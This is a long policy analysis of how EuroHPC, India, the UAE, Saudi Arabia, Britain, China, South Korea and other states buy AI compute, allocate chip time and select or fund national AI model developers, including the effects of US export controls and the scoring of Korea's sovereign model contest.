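European countries buy their largest public supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU runs with its member states and some neighbours. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists 19 AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help people use them for AI, and 13 "antennas", which mostly give users in other countries access to them. Start-ups and small firms get this help free. The best-known machine, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

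The planned AI gigafactories are much bigger, and the public sector will be more a customer than an owner. EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026. Companies, investors and public bodies form consortia to build and run the sites, and EuroHPC and several governments will jointly buy computing time from the winners. There may be as many as seven gigafactories, funded by up to €10 billion of EU and national money and at least €20 billion of private investment, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The public share of a third is a little below the share Japan's trade ministry paid of its chip project in the 1970s.

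EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI Factory. If JUPITER is the benchmark, that means 72,000 to 96,000 chips. The budget looks sufficient, since seven sites sharing €30 billion would have about €4.3 billion ($5 billion) each, enough for roughly 125,000 chips at $40,000 per installed chip. But all seven together would cost only about 5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

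National funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is taking time to secure. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. The deadline slipped to 3 December, and EuroHPC then moved it to 4 February 2027 for one of the tender's two lots, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their funds. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* gave an earlier timetable, with winners chosen early in 2027 and construction starting the same year. Both dates now look optimistic. EuroHPC writes the rules for the whole continent but cannot make a finance ministry pay, and Japan's AI headquarters has the same weakness at home.

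Europeans also disagree about how European the sites have to be. In a March 2026 letter, the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud company holds a dominant or controlling position. It did not ask for European chips, which would have been unrealistic. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the winning consortia can get hardware. European operators will probably run the sites on American chips.

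### India's discounted chips

India rents the chips for its national AI mission from private cloud companies. The government invites bids, approves the companies that accept the lowest bid price, and lists their chips on a public portal. Rajya Sabha (2025), a written answer in the upper house of parliament, gives the early results. Bidders had offered 14,517 chips against a target of 10,000, at an average of 115 rupees per chip per hour. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible users, which can lower the average to 69 rupees.

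By February 2026, India's portal offered more than 38,000 chips at 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour, according to the government's press bureau (PIB, 2026). The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has put the world price at $2.50 to $3 an hour, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

Users may well pay more than the advertised price of 65 rupees. IndiaAI's customer guide, *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026), lists a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, at about 3,175 rupees an hour on demand. That is about 397 rupees per chip, or 238 after the maximum subsidy. The 65-rupee figure is presumably an average that includes weaker chips and longer contracts.

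Under this arrangement, India got almost four times its target number of chips without building a data centre, and if a chip becomes obsolete, a private company bears the loss. But the government cannot tell these companies what to buy. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, complains that many of the chips are better suited to running models than to training large ones.

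### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital, land and cheap energy but few domestic companies that could fill an enormous data centre, so they are building largely for foreign users. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a state-backed company, leads the project with American partners. The first large part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt centre. G42 probably owns the centre's chips, and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

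The 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to an analyst firm's estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Epoch AI estimates the phase's computing power at the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, which is consistent because a GB300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100. It projects that the first phase will start up in December 2026 and that the full gigawatt will follow around January 2028, at a capital cost of about $38 billion.

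Those dates are partly guesses because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were half finished. In October 2026, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the 200 megawatts were almost complete. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) notes that the rest of the campus is mostly still only planned. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

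At one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have about two million H100-equivalents, not far short of China's official total of about 2.6 million. OpenAI would be the one using the UAE site's computing power.

Hosting has also made the UAE a target. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate and showed it on a map next to an air base used by American aircraft. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September that planners now want a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with air defences around them. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Spreading the machines out would make the UAE safer but less attractive to its main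 customer, because a single huge site is the cheapest way to train a large model.

Saudi Arabia has put its data centres under one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund owned all of it until November 2026, when the state oil company, Aramco, took 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain already runs a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and also has machines with AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

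In October 2026 Humain raised its planned Nvidia purchases to as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts of this are for an unnamed American customer. Another foreign tenant, the cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a separate site in Neom, on the Red Sea, from late 2027.

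Humain aims for three gigawatts by 2030. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the company wants to sign customers before it builds, then use their contracts to raise money from outside investors. This is prudent finance, but it gives priority to whoever signs the biggest contract. If Nebius takes its full 50 of the 84 megawatts, 34 are left for Saudi users and everyone else.

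### Washington's conditions

American export law controls how many chips reach the Gulf and who may run them. In November 2025 the US government let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company's allowance is about a third of what Stargate UAE needs for its first 200 megawatts.

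The UAE got better terms in July 2026. Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies and a list of American firms can now receive advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, presented the change as recognition of the UAE's support in the war with Iran. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also records that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

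The UAE's two approved companies, G42 and Core42, will lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security acts, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Under the rule itself, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the two must apply again to keep their approval if they have not "become U.S. companies" by that date. The rule does not explain what this would involve. It is a remarkable condition for one state to set for another, because G42 is the UAE's national champion and its chairman is the country's national security adviser.

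A further American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies worldwide, limits whom a host may serve. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre gives companies headquartered in China, or in about twenty other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule also covers later changes of use, so a host cannot buy chips for an American tenant and then switch to a Chinese one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chips for the UAE still need a licence unless every party is on the approved list.

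American policy can also change without a new rule. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. Most of the academics and executives the newspaper interviewed expected Gulf companies to benefit because they would face less American competition. That seems more plausible for a Saudi maker of cooling systems than for a data centre whose tenant is OpenAI.

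### Who gets computing time in India

India comes closest to open application. Recognised start-ups, small businesses, students, researchers and government bodies can all use its computing portal, but each group must meet conditions. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (at least five papers each cited at least five times) or an equivalent citation record. Start-ups must show experience with AI.

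According to its portal, IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Larger requests go to a committee, which takes proposals from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its list of approved users on the 10th of the next, so a start-up waits between two and six weeks. It then has 30 days to start using the machines before the approval expires.

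Five thousand chip-hours would keep an eight-chip server busy for 26 days, which is enough to adapt an existing model to a new task but far too little to train a large one. Singh also reports a cloud consultant's complaint that a single lease lasts at most seven days, which is a problem for a job that needs two weeks without interruption.

In early 2026, Takshashila, a think tank in Bengaluru, counted just over 300 users on the portal and 15,114 of its roughly 40,000 chips in use. It suspects that the paperwork keeps people away, and would prefer vouchers, similar to those Chinese cities hand out, that developers could spend with any cloud provider that meets common technical standards. Slow approval is a plausible cause but probably not the only one, given what Subbarao says about the mix of chips. The owners may also be renting some of the chips counted as unused to other customers.

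Some of the people Singh interviewed question the aim of spreading chips widely. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY thinks India should concentrate them on a few strong players, because scale matters so much in frontier models. Subbarao would start with small, easy allocations for researchers in areas such as Indian languages and safety, and give start-ups more as they showed results. South Korea partly does what Balaji suggests by awarding chips to the leading teams in a national model competition.

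### Who gets computing time in Britain

Britain's public AI supercomputers make up the AI Research Resource. The largest, the state-funded Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Applicants can get time on it in several ways. When the machine was new, an independent panel of AI researchers judged proposals. The criteria in the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* included ambition and some proof that the applicant was held back by a lack of compute rather than expertise. A separate scheme from UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, is open to academics and companies. Teams new to the machines get a trial month and must show they can use them well before receiving the rest of their hours, Startup Mag reports.

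The government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with up to £500 million. The fund chooses start-ups more as an investor would, and offers each successful company up to a million free chip-hours. Applicants must do substantial AI research in Britain. According to its *Procurement* page, the fund looks for strategic relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for compute. At the world price Vaishnaw cited, a million hours would cost a start-up $2.5 million to $3 million.

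In its first three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours, according to Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). This equals about 7,600 chips running nonstop for a year. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names Isambard-AI as the fund's source of compute. The supercomputer could supply at most about 48 million chip-hours a year, even if scientists used none of them.

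The UK's Sovereign AI Fund gave its first six start-ups just over 3 million hours of computing time in total, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog post on the official announcement. In June the fund doubled the compute available to start-ups. If the original 3 million hours doubled, the total would still be only about a tenth of what applicants requested. The application round has since closed.

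The 67 million figure overstates the real need. Compute was free, so applicants had no reason to limit their requests, and most requests probably cover more than a few months of work. Still, start-ups do have trouble getting chips elsewhere. An employee of io.net, a company that sells access to scattered chips, writes in TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* that rental prices for Nvidia's newest chips rose by nearly half in two months in 2026. He describes a start-up that signed a contract and then waited another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times the price. He says a typical British company needs 500 chips for eight weeks, which is about 670,000 chip-hours and would fit within one award from the fund.

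Britain turned start-ups away while India had chips to spare. Roughly 25,000 chips on India's portal had no users, more than three times as many as were needed to meet all the British requests. Britain's mistake is to charge nothing, so it has to refuse most of what people ask for. India's is to add a committee even though it charges users at least 60% of the cost, which already discourages frivolous requests. India could drop most of its checks on mid-sized requests without much risk, at least while so many chips are unused.

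The British government plans to spend £2 billion to expand its public compute twentyfold by 2030, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report. Twenty Isambard supercomputers would have about 109,000 chips. That would transform British research, but it is less than half the computing power that Stargate UAE should have in its first 200 megawatts. The Stargate machines could work through all 67 million hours in under two weeks.

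### What a country gains from its own data centre

Companies in a country without a national data centre rent computing time or models from American cloud providers. A country that builds one still depends on the United States for chips, the software that runs on them and permission to import replacements. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites a CNAS finding that Nvidia supplied the chips for 52% of the infrastructure projects in its index. American firms supplied all 38,000 chips on India's portal. An official Indian statement describes such chips as "primarily manufactured in one country", without naming it. Read literally, this means Taiwan, although the US government issues the export licences.

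The UAE's dependence has changed more than most. According to Joshi, it first tried to use both American and Chinese technology, until the Biden administration restricted chip exports to it in 2023 over its ties to Chinese firms. It then cut back its Chinese links and moved closer to American companies, which in her account deepened its reliance on Washington "in lieu of Beijing". National models show a similar dependence. In CNAS's index, most of those with a disclosed base are adapted from foreign models, and three-fifths of those bases are American.

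Depending on a foreign company's model is worse than depending on imported chips. The company can withdraw the model overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. Chips already in the country keep working when exports stop, and a data centre can run for several years before its machines wear out or become too outdated. Its owner would lose updates and spare parts but would have time to look for another supplier.

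Hosting computers at home also gives a state legal control over them. Its courts and regulators can inspect the building, and its government can require that health records stay there. India is using this control in a deal with G42, which agreed in February 2026 to set up a large supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras and an Emirati university. The funding is Emirati and the chips are American, but Indian law governs the data, which must stay in the country. Joshi calls this kind of arrangement "managed interdependence" and considers it a realistic goal for most countries.

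A host state's control over computing power depends on who owns the chips and what the contract allows. Britain owns Isambard-AI and could give the whole machine to its health service or army at short notice. The UAE could in principle seize machines that OpenAI uses, but it would risk its licence-free status and all later shipments, so it could do this at most once. Hosting still gives the UAE some bargaining power, because American companies would also lose a great deal from a seizure. In an emergency, a small machine that the state controls is more useful than a share in a much larger one.

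A few thousand chips are enough for a useful fallback. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or the memory of 15 to 20 of Isambard's chips. The whole machine could run more than 250 copies at once, each serving many users. Isambard is far too small to train such a model, so Britain would rely on developers abroad to keep publishing theirs.

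Models well below the frontier can also be worth having. CNAS gives the example of Apertus, which Swiss researchers trained from scratch. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

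## How trailing states choose and support AI developers

Every government that wants a domestic AI model has to decide who builds it, how to pay them and what to do if they fall behind. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built the AI model Apertus without having to compete for the role. South Korea makes its AI companies compete for state-supplied chips and has so far eliminated three of the six teams. China has thousands of AI firms and mostly lets the market decide which ones survive.

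### Four ways to back a developer

A state lab is a research institute that a government founds and mostly funds, paying for staff and machines out of the budget. Officials' main choice is whom to appoint as director. The lab earns little from customers, so nobody outside government can force it to close when its models fall behind. Governments more often give a lagging lab new tasks than close it, although Japan did close the institute behind its Fifth Generation computers.

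Governments support a national champion with capital, contracts or protection. A small country may have only one or two candidates, so size and connections can count for as much as quality. Dropping a champion is hard because it has staff, customers and allies in parliament. France backed its computer maker CII for most of a decade before it gave up on keeping the company independent.

Governments can also run an elimination contest. They invite applications, give several teams similar resources for a few months, score the models and cut the weakest team. This makes it routine to stop supporting a losing team. Scoring is the weak point, because officials have to decide what counts as a good model while the leading models keep improving.

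In open rivalry, the state pays for things every company can use, such as data centres, power lines and computing vouchers, and lets customers and investors choose the winner. A failing company runs out of money or loses its researchers, and no official has to admit a mistake. This only works in a country with many capable companies, which among trailing states mostly means China.

### China's state labs and private developers

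China combines state labs with open competition. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city's backing, publishes the open-weight InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a platform for testing other developers' models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, has support from the city and the science ministry.

In China, the labs led at first. In 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Companies overtook the labs after ChatGPT appeared, and the models closest to the American ones now come from firms such as Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led Wu Dao, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot. BAAI probably did more for Chinese AI through these people than through the model.

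State labs now do much of the work that brings little commercial reward, including testing tools, shared datasets and basic research. Government institutions produced 25.1% of China's AI publications, according to Stanford figures in China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. No rule requires this division of work, and the Shanghai lab still trains its own models. But a public institute would struggle to outbid ByteDance and Tencent, which Lin reports have offered millions to researchers at rival companies.

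Chinese local governments also invest in private AI companies. About one in three Chinese start-ups took investment directly from state institutions between 2019 and 2023, according to figures from the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. In early 2025 Zhipu, though based in Beijing, raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks.

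Companies were still entering China's AI model market in 2026. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now building their own models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The three appear to be the game studio miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan.

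Established developers have responded to the competition by cutting prices. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Mid-sized developers suffered most. Lin notes that in 2026 DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%, a cut it called permanent.

### Managed pluralism or central command

An official slogan describes the Chinese approach as "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, takes the slogan fairly literally, describing a state that plans energy, computing, chips and talent supply together, then invites companies to compete on what it has built. Yu calls the result "managed pluralism".

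The opposing view is that Beijing directs the whole effort, allocating capital, mobilising companies and recruiting talent under a long-term plan. On this view, private ownership matters little because the law allows the state to compel any firm. Lin reports that Washington has largely adopted this view since China published its national AI plan in 2017, but argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has.

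Beijing does not seem to command China's AI developers. If it did, it would presumably have chosen a few of them and stopped the price war. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder funded the company, and it went back to training on Nvidia's chips despite official pressure.

China takes a less pluralistic approach to chips. Officials ration imported chips and use a state fund known as the Big Fund to back chosen domestic chipmakers. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists the fund's three rounds as 138.7 billion yuan, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The first round backed the chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, among others.

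So Yu's reading fits the developers, while the command reading fits their supplies. Beijing could still extend its command to the developers, since even Lin accepts that it has the legal power.

### What China's state investors picked

Chinese governments also buy shares in young companies through "guidance funds", which work much like private venture capital but with public money. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $19 million per firm.

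Most of the money was hard to trace because 73% of the funds' investment, in AI and other sectors, went into other funds first. Beraja and colleagues matched the funds and investments listed in two commercial databases with China's company register, which lists shareholders. They then followed the shareholdings through up to four layers and linked more than 90% of the money to firms that make something.

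The $184 billion went to firms classed as AI firms because their registered business descriptions contained words such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". A supplier of factory equipment could qualify, so only some of the money can have gone to anything like a model developer.

To judge whether the state picked well, Beraja and colleagues counted the software each firm had produced before its first investment and again by the end of 2023. Before the investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much as state-backed firms. The state-backed firms' software output then grew faster, by around 500%, but the privately backed firms still had more software in total because they had started with more.

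State funds therefore chose firms that looked weaker, and those firms did well given where they started. It is harder to say why, because Beraja and colleagues could not observe how the same firms would have done without state money. Officials may have spotted promise that private investors missed, or the money and government contacts may have helped ordinary firms grow.

There is some evidence that local knowledge mattered. Firms backed by a government fund from their own region later produced more software than firms backed by outside government funds, although the two groups had looked alike beforehand. The same was true of private funds, so the advantage seems to come from being nearby rather than from being a government fund.

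Private investors also tended to follow the state. Of the 4,115 firms that took both government and private money, 71% got the government money first. Private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly, especially if the firm had produced little software. Private investors may have taken the state's choice as a sign of quality. They may also have concluded that the firm had government connections, which are valuable in China whatever the firm makes. Beraja and colleagues concede that such connections may play a part.

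The state funds reached places that private investors neglected, much as Tsarist Russia's State Bank had. Private funds cluster on the rich coast, while state funds are over-represented in poorer provinces.

A Stanford brief on the research, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, says it remains unclear whether the innovation justified the cost. Many funds have also fallen short of their plans. By 2022 officials had set up 2,107 of them with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, but by a 2023 count they had raised only about half of that, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

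The guidance funds do not pay for China's largest models. China's technology giants and three big telecom companies expected to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). That is more than a third of what the guidance funds invested in 24 years.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its national AI model project in June 2025. It aimed for models that perform at least 95% as well as the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The ministry would lend teams chips and data, eliminate teams in three evaluations, and support the last two until the end of 2027.

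In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company; the mobile operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research, part of the electronics group; NC AI, the AI business of the game company NCSoft; and the start-up Upstage. The ministry did not choose Kakao, which runs the most popular messaging app.

Each team had 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the remaining teams got about 1,000 each in the second half. An official told Seoul Shinmun (*한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락*, 2026) that renting 1,000 for six months costs around 40 billion won ($30 million). A team that used all 1,000 for a single six-month training run, at 40% of their peak speed, could do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-5. Teams use much of their compute for experiments,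 so a team relying on the state's chips alone would have far less for its training run.

The first evaluation in South Korea's sovereign AI project, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests), 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' opinions. LG came first in all three. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. It said Naver had adapted existing foreign models, although the rules required teams to train from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. Naver had used open-source technology from Alibaba. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) reports that critics also saw similarities between Upstage's model and Zhipu's, and between SK Telecom's and DeepSeek's. Both teams stayed in.

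With three teams left, the ministry opened an extra place to newcomers and to companies that had already lost. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined. *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) cites an industry insider who said many companies saw limited returns for the risk. The place went to a small start-up, Motif Technologies.

Motif then produced the strongest model in the contest but was eliminated. In August 2026 its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, tenth among companies worldwide and the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. The ministry eliminated Motif five days after those scores came out. At first the ministry published only the top and average marks from its evaluation. It released all the marks after Motif filed an objection and the other teams agreed. 송's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG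 뒤이어* gives the full breakdown.

| Team | Raw index score (out of 100) | Index points (25) | State benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry seems to have converted the index by dividing each score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four points. This choice decided which company was eliminated. If the best model had received the full 25 points and the others a proportional score, LG would have come last with about 77.7 points, behind SK Telecom with 80.4, Upstage with 80.2 and Motif with 78.9.

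The ministry has a reasonable defence, because it announced the weights in advance, agreed them with the companies, and wanted models that people would use. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had done worse on usability and applicability, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). SK Telecom could point to commercial services with many customers. But such criteria favour companies that are already large. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif also asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing. If they had, a familiar brand could easily have added a few of the 25 points.

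The third evaluation began in September. The ministry had planned to name the two finalists by the end of 2026 but now expects to do so in mid-February 2027.

### From elimination to pooling

The South Korean government had doubts about the contest it was running for its national AI model project. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Korean officials and companies concluded that the AI race had entered a different phase.

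In October the ministry announced a separate frontier AI project, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to start in March 2027. The government will buy shares in the project instead of giving grants, so that the public can share any profit, and private investors must match its money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, several times what a chip and its share of the server normally cost, so it presumably also covers buildings, power and some years of operation.

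The contestants asked for this change. Ryu said the ministry had considered giving more chips to competing companies, but the companies told it that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources. He also admitted that the contest had stigmatised the losers. When a country is trying to train one very large model, splitting chips equally among rivals leaves none of them with enough.

Pooling removes the state's main protection against a bad choice. If the venture falls behind, the government will own part of it and have no rival to switch to. France was in a similar position with CII. But South Korea is probably still far enough from the frontier for the catch-up model of Acemoglu and colleagues to favour backing one venture.

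The new target is more modest than the old one. Ryu said it was unrealistic to try to match American companies and hopes to come close to China's best open models. The ministry plans to invite applications in December, as soon as parliament approves the budget and before the old contest has produced its winners. The old contest's finalists won't be admitted automatically but may get some preference. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, questions whether the old project is still needed, since companies and public bodies would probably choose a successful frontier model over its models.

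### Model builders in five other countries

Abu Dhabi relies on organisations close to its ruling family and does not hold public contests to choose developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state lab, built the Falcon models, and the 180-billion-parameter version was among the largest models that anyone could download in 2023. G42 and the emirate's AI university developed Jais, an Arabic and English model, and K2 Think, a reasoning model whose first version was adapted from an Alibaba model. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, according to Joshi, but most of that is not for models. Officials can stop funding a weak model without having to explain the decision.

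India picks start-ups and research groups in batches. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, as its first model builder and promised it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. By September it had added eleven more developers, including BharatGen, a consortium of universities. The arrangement is partly a competition, but Sarvam got a large share of the chips early, so it is also partly a search for a national champion. In February 2026 Sarvam launched a 105-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

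Japan's trade ministry subsidises many developers at once. Its GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, pays part of the computing bill for a group of companies and universities for several months and then opens a new call. The first group of about ten included the start-up Sakana AI and the University of Tokyo. Developers have to apply again when their support ends, so none is publicly eliminated. The programme spreads experience widely but gives no team enough compute for a frontier model. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the ministry was planning about 1 trillion yen in support over five years for one new company, with SoftBank among its backers. Ten months later, South Korea also concluded that it should concentrate its support.

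Switzerland treated its model as public research. The federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code along with the model, which companies almost never do. The developers have no investors to satisfy, so they can serve small languages and cautious public offices, but they also have no sales to pay for a much larger successor.

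France has come closest to letting the market choose and support AI developers. Private investors own most of Mistral AI, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led its 2025 funding round with €1.3 billion. The French state holds a minority stake through its investment bank, Bpifrance, and its armed forces are a customer. The state also lobbies for European suppliers, and in November 2025 President Macron called for a European preference in public procurement, according to CSET. Unlike CII, Mistral would survive without this support.

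### How good the national models are

On 2 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 66 points. The best Korean model listed, Upstage's Solar Pro 4, had 14. The telecom company KT's model had 11, SK Telecom's A.X K2 had 9 and LG's K-EXAONE had 8, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Motif was not on the list.

A.X K2 had scored 35 in August, when the same model was tested on an earlier version of the index. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so Motif's 47 in August does not put it level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 in late November. The old version probably overstated the ability of the Korean models, much as public tests overstate that of open models. Chinese developers, with a score in the forties, are six to nine months behind, so the Korean models on the list are probably well over a year behind.

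LG's newest model, K-EXAONE 2.5, may be better than that. LG released it in November and reported a score of 74.6 on a test of office automation, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for Zhipu's GLM 5.3, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The previous version had scored 16.9. But LG ran the tests itself, and the DeepSeek model is a lightweight one, according to 이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (2026). GLM 5.3 also beat LG's model on three of the four tests that LG published.

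Other trailing states seem no closer to the leaders than South Korea. In August all four Korean teams scored above the main European and Canadian models, according to Seoul Shinmun's report on the ministry's briefing. The Swiss, Emirati and Indian models are mostly smaller, and their makers promote them more for language, openness or privacy than for raw ability.

National models can trail foreign ones even in their own language. Researchers at Seoul National University put 9,396 Korean-language questions to domestic and foreign models, and the foreign ones came first in all seven areas. The gap between the best foreign and best domestic model was under 4 percentage points in basic science and almost 24 in common-sense reasoning (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). The Korean models were older versions than those in the state contest, so the current gap may be smaller.

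### Who uses them

Bae admitted in a Facebook post in September that many Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models. These are free and stronger than the domestic ones, so companies have little reason to choose a weaker model out of patriotism.

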